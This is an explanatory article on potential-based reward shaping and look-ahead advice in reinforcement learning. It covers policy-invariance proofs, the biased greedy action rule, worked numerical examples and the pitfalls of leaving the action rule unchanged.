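# Potential-based advice: shaping rewards that depend on actions

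## Reinforcement learning, shaping rewards and state potentials

Potential-based advice gives a reinforcement learning program hints during training, in the form of extra rewards for actions that a designer thinks promising. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The computer scientists Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan introduced the method in 2003 as an extension of potential-based reward shaping, an older technique whose hints depend only on the situations the agent gets into. A proof shows that hints of the older kind, however bad, leave the best behaviour in the task unchanged. The main question about potential-based advice is whether a similar result holds when hints also depend on actions.

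### Values and how an agent learns them

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and gives the agent a numerical reward r. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps until the reward arrives. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1. Many tasks run in episodes, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state.

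The Q-value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. An action can bring no immediate reward and still have a high Q-value because of where it leads. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value first among its practical pitfalls. An agent that knew the Q-values of an optimal policy, one with the highest achievable return from every state, could follow the plain greedy rule without further planning. This rule chooses the action with the highest learned Q-value. During training the agent has only estimates, so it usually tries other actions from time to time. A common scheme, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε.

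After each step the agent corrects its estimate for the pair it has just left. In the algorithm Sarsa the correction is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ],

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Q-learning uses the same formula with one substitution: in place of Q(s′,a′) it puts the largest Q-value available in s′, whichever action the agent goes on to take. Suppose, as an illustration, that Q(s,a) is 5, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5, and that the next state offers one action worth 10 and another worth 2. If the agent explores and takes the poor action, Sarsa lowers the estimate to 3.9. Q-learning raises it to 7.5.

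Sarsa is an on-policy method, meaning that it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploratory moves. Q-learning is off-policy, since it learns the value of the greedy policy even while the agent follows a different one. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, show the difference on a grid where the shortest route to the goal runs along a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With ε at 0.1, Q-learning learned the values of the route along the edge, but random moves kept making the agent fall. Sarsa learned a longer path away from the edge and collected more reward per episode during training. If ε shrinks to zero, both methods end up with the optimal route, but with ε held fixed, Sarsa converges to the values of the ε-greedy policy, as *A Survey of Reinforcement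 Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. The next action a′ will matter later because one form of advice includes it in the reward.

Both updates use bootstrapping, which means they correct one estimate using another learned estimate, the Q-value at s′, instead of waiting for the complete return. Monte Carlo learning waits until the episode ends and uses the rewards actually received. Bootstrapping lets an agent learn during an episode, but an error in one estimate spreads to the estimates updated from it.

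The trace parameter λ gives a range of methods in between. An algorithm such as Sarsa(λ) keeps a trace for each recently visited state-action pair and multiplies it by γλ at every step. Each new correction changes the pairs' values in proportion to their traces. At λ = 0 only the latest pair's value changes, as in the one-step update above, and at λ = 1 the agent in effect learns from complete returns.

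### Why designers add rewards, and what went wrong with the bicycle

Many tasks give a reward only on success. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, describe why learning is difficult when the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. All failed attempts have the same return, so the agent cannot tell a near miss from aimless wandering until it reaches the goal by luck. Even then, it must work out which of its many actions led to the reward. A shaping reward F is an extra reward that a designer adds to the task's own reward r during training, so that the agent learns from r + F and gets some indication of progress early on.

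An agent trained with shaping rewards maximises the total reward it receives, even when doing so leads it away from the intended task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used Sarsa(λ) to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point, collecting rewards while heading towards the goal and receiving no penalty while heading away. Circling was good behaviour under those rewards, so the learning algorithm was not at fault.

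The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a smaller version, in which a bicycle moves along a short chain of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, the goal gives 100, there is no discounting, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more than the goal would give it. The remedy in the slides is to subtract 3 for every step backwards. The round trip then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

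### State potentials

That remedy is a special case of a general form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lacked it. The designer attaches a number to each state, the state potential Φ(s), which will typically be higher for states that look closer to success. The shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

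F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem has two halves. A shaping reward of this form guarantees policy invariance, the property that adding it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, for any choice of Φ. Conversely, unless one assumes something more about the task, any other added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is harmless too, but that gives the agent no hints.)

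The first half rests on a cancellation. Take a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The move into s₁ contributes +γΦ(s₁) to the return. The move out of s₁ comes one step later, so its −Φ(s₁) carries a factor γ and removes that contribution exactly. The same happens at every state in the middle of the path. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for a path of finite length, and only the two ends remain:

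total shaping = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and an episode passes through states with potentials 1, 4, 2 and 0. The three shaping rewards are 2.6, −2.2 and −2. Discounted to the start, they are 2.6, −1.98 and −1.62, which add up to −1. An agent that jumps straight from the first state to the last gets a single shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − 1, which is also −1. The detour through the state with potential 4 brings an early bonus, but the later negative rewards offset all of it.

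The effect on Q-values follows at once. Q(s,a) is an average of returns over the paths that begin with action a in state s. Every one of these paths starts in s, so shaping adds the same −Φ(s) to each return, provided the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) is zero. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, that term shrinks to nothing as N grows. Writing Q′ for the Q-values under the shaped reward,

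Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

The subtracted term does not contain a. If two actions in a state are worth 5 and 7 and the state has potential 4, their shaped values are 1 and 3, so the second action is still better by 2. The action gap is the difference between the true value of the best action in a state and the true value of another action, and a state potential does not change it. The plain greedy rule therefore picks the same action from the true values with or without shaping. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any fixed policy, not only optimal ones, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is nearly optimal, by the same margin, in the original task.

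The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but not that a particular learner will reach one, or that it will learn faster. In principle, the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. This makes the shaped reward zero on average for the best action and negative for every worse one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent this potential on a 25-by-25 grid and found that its success depended on its initial Q-values. It found good routes quickly when they were zero, but had not converged after 100,000 training steps when they were 1 or −1.

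### Terminal states

In an episodic task, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can favour one ending over another, because the final state depends on the agent's actions. Grześ gives an example with two goals. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to a goal with reward 0 and potential 1000, and the other leads to a goal with reward 100 and potential 10. The shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1), the agent learns to prefer the goal with no reward.

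The solution is to give every terminal state potential zero, whatever the designer's formula would assign to it. This returns the comparison above to 0 against 100. Omitting the shaping reward on the last move, as Grześ himself had proposed in earlier work, does not solve the problem, because the sum then ends with the potential of the state before the goal, which also depends on the agent's choices. Giving all goals the same nonzero potential is safe only when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, the leftover term depends on the length of the episode, so a positive constant rewards the agent for finishing early.

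The condition also applies to episodes that the experimenter cuts off at a time limit. If an episode ends in a state, that state's potential must be zero at that point, but it can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

Because the terminal state has zero potential, the last move subtracts the potential of the state before it. If that potential is 5 and the goal reward is 1, the agent gets −4 for reaching the goal. The total reward for the episode is still correct, but in its first episodes a learner is penalized for reaching the goal. Müller and Kudenko's 2026 method avoids this by keeping all potentials below 0.9 when the goal reward is 1.

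### From states to actions

Designers used to write potentials by hand, for example as an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. More recent work tries to produce them automatically from demonstrations, logical specifications of the task or the output of language models. In the 2026 method just mentioned, a small vision language model, which takes both images and text, compares pairs of images from the task and picks the one closer to a goal described in words. The method then fits a potential to these choices. Wrong choices are tolerable because a bad state potential can slow learning but cannot change which policies are optimal. This potential depends only on the state, as does the one that Müller and Kudenko rescale and shift in their 2025 paper. Most work of this kind still uses state potentials, which is understandable when the evidence is a picture of a scene, because the picture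 shows where things are but not what the agent is about to do.

Much practical knowledge is about which action to take, though. In mountain car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to get out. A useful hint is "accelerate in the direction you are moving". A state potential can't express this directly, because Φ(s) is one number for the whole state and the hint is about which action to choose within a state. The designer could give high potential to states in which the car is fast, but a car climbing the slope loses speed even at full throttle, so this potential would penalise the agent for following the hint. To do better, the designer has to work out where each action leads and how good it is to be there, which is much of what the agent was supposed to learn. When two actions lead to the same next state,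 a state potential cannot distinguish between them.

An action potential Φ(s,a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. The hint is then easy to express, with Φ(s,a) equal to 1 if the throttle matches the direction of motion and 0 otherwise. Wiewiora and colleagues built two shaping rewards from such potentials: look-ahead advice, which uses the next action, and look-back advice, which uses the previous one. The 1999 proof does not carry over directly to either, because it requires the subtracted term to be the same for every action in a state. A Φ(s,a) that met this requirement would contain no advice.

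## Look-ahead advice and the action rule it requires

Look-ahead advice has the same form as a state-based shaping reward, with an action potential in place of the state potential. An agent that takes action a in state s, arrives in s′ and has a′ as its next action receives

F(s,a,s′,a′) = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

on top of the task's own reward. In a terminal state there is no next action, and Φ counts as zero there for the same reason as before. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, offered this as one of two ways to give an agent arbitrary advice without altering the optimal policy. For look-ahead advice the promise comes with a condition: the agent also has to change the rule by which it picks actions.

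### A reward that depends on what the agent does next

An ordinary reward function depends on the state, the action and the next state. Look-ahead advice also depends on the next action, which the agent's policy chooses.

With the mountain car hint, Φ = 1 when the throttle matches the direction of motion and 0 otherwise. Let γ = 0.9 and suppose the car accelerates in the direction it is moving. If it follows the hint again on the next step, the shaping reward for the first step is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. If it ignores the hint on the next step, that reward is −1, even though the first action and its physical result are the same. An agent that follows the hint in the next state with probability p receives an average shaping reward of 0.9p − 1 for the first action, so this average depends on the agent's policy in the next state. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) point out this dependence in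 their account of the 2003 method in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*.

Adding a state-based shaping reward to a Markov decision process gives another Markov decision process with the same states, and the 1999 theorem relates the optimal policies of the two. Look-ahead advice gives a different reward function for every policy, so there is no single shaped process to compare with the original. If the agent follows a fixed policy π, one can still work out how the advice changes the Q-values of π.

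Let the agent start with the pair (s₀,a₀) and go through (s₁,a₁), (s₂,a₂) and so on. The terms in the middle cancel as they did for state potentials, and after N steps the sum is

total advice = γᴺΦ(s_N,a_N) − Φ(s₀,a₀).

The leftover term disappears under the same conditions as before. For example, if the car follows the hint, ignores it, follows it again and the episode then ends, the shaping rewards are −1, 0.9 and −1. Discounted to the start, they are −1, 0.81 and −0.81, which sum to −1, the negative of the first pair's potential.

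Every path that counts towards the Q-value of (s,a) begins with that pair. Writing Q^π for the Q-values of π in the original task and Q′^π for its Q-values with advice,

Q′^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − Φ(s,a).

Look-ahead advice subtracts Φ(s, a), which depends on the action, so it can reverse the ranking of two actions. A state potential leaves the ranking unchanged because it subtracts the same Φ(s) for every action in a state.

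### One policy at a time

The same π appears on both sides of that identity, but later papers often replace it with a star, writing Q* for optimal Q-values. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, give the identity for a fixed policy and then switch to the star when they discuss choosing actions. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, make the same switch after deriving the identity for every policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an agent that learns the optimal policy for the task reward plus advice, and then recovers the optimal policy for the task.

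In an ordinary Markov decision process, the optimal Q-value of (s,a) is both the highest value any policy can achieve after taking a in s and the value of continuing greedily, picking the action with the highest optimal Q-value in each later state. With look-ahead advice these two values can differ, so the star is ambiguous. The starred formula is correct if the star means "highest achievable by any policy". Φ(s,a) does not depend on what the agent does after a, so the policy that maximizes Q^π(s,a) also maximizes Q^π(s,a) − Φ(s,a). But that policy is the optimal policy of the original task, which need not pick the action with the largest shaped Q-value in each state.

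So it would be a mistake to run a standard algorithm on the shaped rewards until it converges and add Φ only at the end. The algorithm may have learned the values of the wrong policy, and adding Φ would then give that policy's Q-values under the original rewards. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, avoid the ambiguity by stating that their π* is optimal in the original environment and not necessarily in the shaped one.

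### The biased greedy rule

Once the policy is explicit, the required action rule takes one line. An optimal policy π* chooses an action with the highest Q^π*(s,a). By the identity this is the same as the highest Q′^π*(s,a) + Φ(s,a). An agent that learns from advised rewards should therefore choose

the action a that maximises Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a),

where Q is its learned estimate. This is the biased greedy rule. Suppose two actions are truly worth 5 and 4 and have potentials 2 and 0. With advice their Q-values are 3 and 4, so the plain greedy rule would pick the worse action. The sums are 5 and 4 again. Forbes and colleagues describe the step as removing the potentials from the learned Q-values; since the advice subtracted Φ, removing it means adding Φ.

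The correction is needed because the two potential terms for an action go into different Q-value estimates. When the agent chooses a′ in s′, the reward for the previous move includes γΦ(s′,a′), which goes into the estimate for (s,a). The offsetting −Φ(s′,a′) goes into the estimate for (s′,a′). The Q-values in s′ therefore include the subtraction but not the addition, and the more strongly the designer recommends an action, the more its Q-value is lowered. Adding Φ to the Q-values when the agent chooses an action cancels the subtraction.

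The biased greedy rule also conveys most of the advice to the agent. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who recommends the same action in two neighbouring states and sets its potential to 1 in both. Without discounting, the shaping reward for moving from one state to the other is 1 − 1 = 0, and they conclude that the information is lost. This is true of the reward, but the biased greedy rule still adds 1 to the recommended action's value when it compares actions in each state. If all learned values start at zero, the agent follows the advice from its first step.

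In principle, the best action potential is the optimal Q-function. The correct learned values are then zero for every state-action pair, so an agent that starts from zero has nothing left to learn. With the ideal state potential, the agent must still find out which action in each state has a shaped value of zero, and Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments showed how much that search depends on the initial Q-values.

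Exploration also has to account for the bias. In ε-greedy exploration, the greedy moves should use the sums of learned value and potential, while the random moves need no change. Softmax exploration, which gives every action some probability and favours those with higher values, should use the same sums.

### Advice as a starting guess

This doesn't yet show that an agent can learn the right values while its policy, and therefore its reward, keeps changing. Wiewiora and colleagues showed that it can in finite problems by comparing two learners. One receives look-ahead advice and starts from some table of values Q₀. The other receives no advice and starts from Q₀ + Φ. Their Theorem 1 states that if both learn from the same sequence of experiences, with the same step sizes, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

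The proof is by induction. Call the advised learner's estimates Q_adv and the other learner's Q_init. At the start,

Q_init(s,a) = Q_adv(s,a) + Φ(s,a)

for every pair. Suppose this still holds after some number of updates, and the learners then process an experience in which action a in state s brings reward r and leads to s′, with next action a′. The advised learner's error, the quantity it multiplies by α, is

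r + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) + γQ_adv(s′,a′) − Q_adv(s,a).

The other learner's error is

r + γQ_init(s′,a′) − Q_init(s,a).

Substituting Q_adv + Φ for each Q_init turns the second line into the first. Both learners therefore add the same number to their estimate for (s,a), so the difference between the tables remains Φ, and the same argument applies to the next experience.

As a numerical example, let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let Q₀ be zero everywhere. The pair (s,a) has potential 2. In s′ the agent can go right, with potential 3, or left, with potential 0. The agent takes a in s, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in s′, where its next action is to go right.

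| | Advised learner | Learner initialised at Q₀ + Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a in s before the update | 0 | 2 |
| Value of right in s′ | 0 | 3 |
| Shaping reward | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | none |
| Error | 1 + 0.7 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.7 | 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 1.7 |
| Value of a in s after the update | 0.85 | 2.85 |

The values after the update still differ by 2, the potential of the pair.

By Corollary 1 of the 2003 paper, the advised learner's biased greedy policy is identical to the plain greedy policy of the learner that starts from Q₀ + Φ, provided that both have had the same experiences. The policies match because the biased rule adds to Q_adv exactly the amount by which Q_init exceeds it. In a finite problem, tabular Q-learning reaches the optimal Q-values from any initial values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Under these conditions,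 the greedy policy of the learner that starts from Q₀ + Φ becomes optimal, and so does the advised learner's biased greedy policy, however poor the advice was. The same holds for Sarsa if exploration also fades out.

The numbers above show how bad advice wears off. If both actions in s′ end the episode, with a reward of 0 for right and 1 for left, the designer has recommended the wrong action. On the first try of right, the advised learner receives 0 − 3 and its estimate falls to −1.5, so the sum that guides its choice falls from 3 to 1.5. Two more tries bring the sum to 0.75 and then 0.375. The sum stays above zero, so an agent that followed only the biased greedy rule would never try left, whose sum is still 0. The requirement that the agent keep trying every action solves this problem, because one exploratory move to the left raises that sum to 0.5 and the agent then prefers left.

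The theorem requires both learners to have the same experiences, and there is some disagreement about how much this limits the result. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions "unrealistically strict" and cites this as a reason to prefer shaping over initialization. That seems too harsh for table-based learners. If the advised learner uses biased action selection throughout, the two learners choose each action with the same probability after the same history. Their experiences may differ by chance in any pair of runs, but their performance has the same distribution over many runs. The condition is more of an obstacle for algorithms that change their estimates in ways other than adding errors. The 2025 paper builds on Q-UCB, which caps its estimate of a state's value at the length of the episode. The cap cuts off Q_init and Q_adv at different points,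 so the cancellation in the proof fails.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved the corresponding theorem for state potentials, which require no special action rule. Φ(s) raises all the initial Q-values in a state equally. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax choices depend only on the differences between Q-values, so adding this constant does not change them. Wiewiora adds that the equivalence extends to Sarsa and to versions of these algorithms with eligibility traces.

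The same note contains a warning about speed that applies equally to look-ahead advice. In tasks where the agent has to find a goal, starting values below the true ones can make the search time exponential in the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, starting values above the true ones keep it polynomial, because an action loses value when it turns out worse than expected, and the agent moves on to untried ones. Advice acts as a starting guess at these values, so its overall level matters as well as which actions it favors. Potentials of 1 and 0 for a good and a bad action express the same preference as potentials of 0 and −1, but they give the agent higher starting values.

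### Which next action Q-learning must use

The proof above does not specify how a′ is chosen. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent takes next. The same a′ appears in both the advice and the bootstrapped estimate, so the cancellation works even when a′ is an exploratory action.

Q-learning needs more care because its usual update has a maximum where Sarsa's has Q(s′,a′). The unadvised learner uses the largest Q_init(s′,a′), which equals the largest value of Q_adv(s′,a′) + Φ(s′,a′). To match it, the advised learner must find the biased greedy action in s′, which maximizes this sum, and use that action's potential in the shaping reward and its Q-value in the bootstrapped estimate. The proof no longer holds if the update keeps the standard maximum over Q_adv.

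As an illustration, let the advised learner have these estimates in s′:

| Action in s′ | Q_adv | Φ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| y | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The biased greedy action is y, so the correct contribution of s′ to the update, before discounting, is 3 + 2 = 5. If the program uses the plain greedy action x in both places, it gets 4, which undervalues the state. If it takes the advice from y, the action the agent will choose, but leaves the maximum in the Q-learning formula unchanged, it gets 4 + 2 = 6, which is more than any action in s′ is worth, with or without the advice. A state potential avoids this problem because Φ(s′) is the same for every a′. Adding it before or after taking the maximum gives the same result, so a programmer can add the shaping reward to an existing Q-learning program without changing anything else.

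Under Q-learning, the biased greedy action in s′ may change after the agent records an experience. A program that stores experiences and learns from them repeatedly should therefore store the task's own reward and compute the advice afresh at each update. The shaping rewards along an exploring agent's path also no longer cancel, because the advice for one step uses the potential of the biased greedy action in s′, while the advice for the next step subtracts the potential of the action the agent actually took. This does not harm one-step Q-learning, because its proof relies on comparing single updates, not on summing rewards along the path.

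### When the agent cannot store a value for every pair

The guarantee covers agents that store a separate value for each state-action pair. Agents can't do this in large problems or those with continuous states, so they use a function approximator, which is a formula with adjustable parameters that produces Q-values for many states. A common simple kind describes each pair by a list of features x(s,a) and computes Q(s,a) as a weighted sum, w·x(s,a), where the weights w are adjusted during learning. Pairs with the same features get the same value.

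The biased greedy rule then ranks actions by

w·x(s,a) + 1·Φ(s,a).

Look-ahead advice is thus equivalent to giving an ordinary learner one more feature, Φ, with its weight fixed at 1. The induction proof is almost unchanged. At each step, the two learners compute the same error and apply it to the same adjustable weights.

Learning can reduce the weight of an ordinary misleading feature to zero, but the potential's weight is fixed, so the agent can cancel bad advice only by using its other features to learn −Φ. Whether it can do so depends on how finely those features distinguish situations. Wiewiora and colleagues warn about potentials that make finer distinctions than the approximator. Situations that the approximator cannot tell apart then produce different shaping rewards, and the difference acts as noise in learning. The biased greedy rule can also permanently favor the wrong action.

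A small constructed example shows the second danger. The agent cannot distinguish situations 1 and 2, so it learns one value for left and one for right, shared by both situations. Left earns 1 and right earns 0 in both situations, and either move ends the episode. Without advice, the agent could learn these values perfectly. The designer sets the potential to 4 for right in situation 1 and to 0 for everything else.

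With advice, right brings −4 in situation 1 and 0 in situation 2. If the agent trains on data with both situations equally represented, its estimate for right settles at the average, −2. In situation 1, the biased greedy rule then gives right a score of −2 + 4 = 2 and left a score of 1, so the agent picks right. More data will not help, because −2 is already the best single value for that mixture. Training only on the agent's own choices does not solve the problem either. As long as the agent prefers right in situation 1, most of its experience with right comes from there, and the estimate moves towards −4. At −3 the two actions tie. Once left is ahead, the remaining exploratory tries of right come equally from both situations, so the estimate rises back towards −2 and the agent prefers right again.

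With neural networks, adding Φ as a fixed extra feature is different from initializing the network to output Φ. Xiao and colleagues remark, about state potentials, that the equivalence between shaping and initialization may fail when a learner trains an approximator by gradient descent, because different initial parameters lead to different updates. A network pretrained to output Φ starts with the same predictions as a fresh network with Φ added to its output, but its parameters are different, so it generalizes differently as it learns. Look-ahead advice corresponds to the fresh network with Φ added.

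### Why not just initialise the table?

If an advised learner behaves like one that starts from Q₀ + Φ, the simplest way to give advice is to add Φ to the table's initial values and use an unmodified algorithm with the plain greedy rule. Wiewiora recommends this for state potentials when the states are discrete, and Theorem 1 extends the recommendation to action potentials. The case for it is arguably stronger with action potentials. A state-based shaping reward can be added from outside, by software that intercepts the rewards and leaves the learner alone. Look-ahead advice needs access to the agent's action rule and, for Q-learning, to its update as well, and someone with that much access to a table-based agent could fill in the table instead.

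The case for advice is stronger when the agent does not store its values in a table. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still help in continuous state spaces, because any function of the state can serve as a potential, including one that an agent with a restricted representation could not express. An action potential can be a short program that compares the throttle with the car's velocity, and no one has to find network weights that reproduce it. The potential also does not change during training, whereas a network's initial values in one region of the state space can be overwritten by learning in another. Müller and Kudenko, working with state potentials, adjust the potential to get the benefit of a good initialization because changing the initialization itself is "not always trivial".

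The same freedom lets a designer write a potential Φ with distinctions that the approximator cannot represent, as in the two situations above. A cautious designer would keep Φ about as coarse as the agent's features, though this makes the advice less specific.

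## How look-ahead advice changes the policy when the action rule is left alone

A programmer who adds look-ahead advice to an existing program can easily leave its action rule alone, because that is correct with a state potential. The agent then learns from advised rewards but still follows the plain greedy rule. Correct advice can then leave it with a worse policy than it would have learned without advice. A very small task is enough to show this. The example, and the derivations up to the cart-pole experiment below, come directly from the definitions, not from a published paper.

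### A fork with two exits

Every episode begins in a start state with one action, "go", which gives no reward and leads to a fork. At the fork, the agent can take the good exit for a reward of 1 or the poor exit for a reward of 0.5. Either exit ends the episode. Let γ = 1, so rewards are not discounted. The designer knows which exit is better and sets Φ(fork, good) = 1 and every other potential to 0.

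Terminal states have potential zero, so the shaping reward for taking an exit is minus that exit's potential. The good exit then gives a total reward of 1 − 1 = 0 and the poor exit gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the plain greedy rule picks the poor exit. More training does not help, because 0 and 0.5 are the correct values for the shaped rewards. The choice of algorithm makes no difference either, because after an exit there is no next state to bootstrap from. The biased greedy rule adds the potentials back, so it compares 1 with 0.5 and picks the good exit.

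Other potentials at the fork give different results under the plain rule:

| Φ(fork, good) | Φ(fork, poor) | Shaped value of good | Shaped value of poor | Plain greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | poor |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | good |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | good |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | tie |

Under the plain rule, recommending an exit makes the agent prefer it less. If the advice for the good exit is weak, with a potential of 0.4, the agent still prefers that exit. If the designer recommends the wrong exit, with a potential of 1 on "poor", the agent's preference for the good exit grows from 0.5 to 1.5.

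A programmer checking that advice cannot corrupt the policy would naturally give the agent deliberately bad advice and see whether it still finds the best policy. A program with the wrong action rule passes that test at the fork, because it fails there only when the advice is right.

The last row of the table uses the true Q-values as potentials, which is in principle the best choice for an agent with the biased greedy rule. Under the plain greedy rule, the agent then has no basis for choosing between the exits. If the designer overestimates the values and sets the potentials to 2 and 1, the shaped values are −1 and −0.5, and the agent takes the poor exit.

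The advice does not give the plain learner a head start at the fork either. Suppose the learner's estimates begin at 0 and the step size is 0.5. The first try of the good exit leaves its estimate at 0, while the first try of the poor exit raises its estimate to 0.25. The agent prefers the poor exit from then on. By Theorem 1 of the 2003 paper, the plain learner's estimates equal those of a learner that started from Φ, minus Φ. This difference is 0 for every action at the start, so the plain rule has no preference for the recommended action. As learning goes on, the difference approaches Q − Φ, and subtracting Φ counts against the recommended action.

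The other half of the advice, the bonus γΦ(s′,a′), can still help somewhat. It goes to the previous action, so it may draw the agent towards states where the agent then follows a recommendation. Look-ahead advice could therefore help a plain learner in one part of a task and hurt it in another.

### How strong the advice can be

Suppose an agent already follows an optimal policy π* and has learned the correct advised values for it. These are Q*(s,a) − Φ(s,a), where Q* stands for the original Q-values of π*. Let a* be the best action in s. The plain greedy rule keeps choosing a* if, for every other action a,

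Q*(s,a*) − Φ(s,a*) ≥ Q*(s,a) − Φ(s,a).

Moving the potentials to one side gives

Φ(s,a*) − Φ(s,a) ≤ Q*(s,a*) − Q*(s,a).

The right-hand side is the action gap. The optimal policy is therefore stable under the plain rule only if the best action's potential never exceeds another action's by more than the action gap between them. At equality the two actions tie. The condition must hold in every state, and an agent with perfectly accurate values will depart from π* wherever it fails.

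The gap at the fork is 0.5, so a potential of 0.4 was safe but a potential of 1 was not. A potential that depends only on the state always satisfies the condition, because it makes the left-hand side zero. Advice that ranks the best action below the others also satisfies it, because it makes the left-hand side negative.

Action gaps are often much smaller than the round numbers a designer would choose for potentials. Suppose an agent is 20 steps from the goal on a grid where the only reward is 1 at the goal, with γ = 0.99. A step in the right direction is worth 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.826. A step in the wrong direction adds two moves and is worth 0.99²¹, or about 0.810, so the gap is about 0.016. If the designer sets Φ to 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for every step away, the difference in potential is about sixty times the gap. Making the potentials small enough to fit within the gaps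 would preserve the policy, but a designer who knew the gaps well enough to do this would already know much of the solution.

### The policy a plain learner settles on

When the condition fails, the agent moves away from π*. Its advised rewards then change as well, because they include its next action, and it has to learn new values. Suppose this process settles on some policy g, with estimates that are correct for g. These estimates are Q^g(s,a) − Φ(s,a), and for the plain greedy rule to go on choosing the same actions,

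g(s) must be an action a that maximises Q^g(s,a) − Φ(s,a).

The policy appears on both sides of the equation. An optimal policy is also greedy for its own Q-values, but this one is greedy for its Q-values minus Φ(s,a). Q^g contains only the task's rewards, because the later advice cancels. The agent therefore acts as if each action had a penalty of Φ(s,a) that affects the choice of that action but is not included in the values of earlier actions.

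Such a policy exists if every episode ends within a fixed number of steps and the agent's choices may depend on the number of steps left. With one step left, the Q-values do not depend on g, so one can subtract the potentials and pick the action with the largest result. That choice determines the Q-values one step earlier, and the same procedure can be repeated back to the start. If the action-gap condition holds strictly in every state, this procedure recovers π*.

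The same backward argument bounds the loss in return. If the potentials of different actions in any one state differ by at most D, each choice loses at most D in value, so over an episode of at most N steps, the return of g is at most N × D below optimal. At the fork, D is 1 and the actual loss is 0.5.

In tasks where the agent can keep returning to the same state, there is no last step to work backwards from, and a fixed policy of this kind may not exist. For example, a task with γ = 0.5 might have a single state and two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1 and returns to the same state, while "leave" gives a reward of 3.5 and ends the episode. Leaving is best, and the designer recommends it by giving it a potential of 1.

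If the agent always leaves, the shaped value of leaving is 3.5 − 1 = 2.5. Staying once and then leaving is worth 1 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 2.75, so the plain rule switches to staying. If the agent always stays, staying is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, which is less than the 2.5 for leaving, so the rule switches back. An agent that fully relearned its values after each policy change would alternate between the two policies forever. The biased greedy rule would compare 3.5 with 2.75 and choose to leave.

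### A plan the agent abandons on arrival

Measured from the start state, the advice at the fork doesn't change how much better the good exit is. If the agent goes to the fork and takes the good exit, the first step brings a shaping reward of Φ(fork, good) − Φ(start, go) = 1 and the second brings the task reward minus the potential, 1 − 1 = 0, for a total of 1. If it takes the poor exit, the two steps bring 0 and 0.5, for a total of 0.5. The good exit is better by 0.5, as in the original task, because the fork's potentials cancel over the two steps.

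At the fork, the agent compares 0 with 0.5. The first-step bonus still depends on which exit the agent takes, but the learning algorithm credits it to "go" in the start state, so it doesn't affect the comparison between exits. The plan that was best from the start state is no longer best at the fork, even though the agent has learned nothing new on the way. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent.

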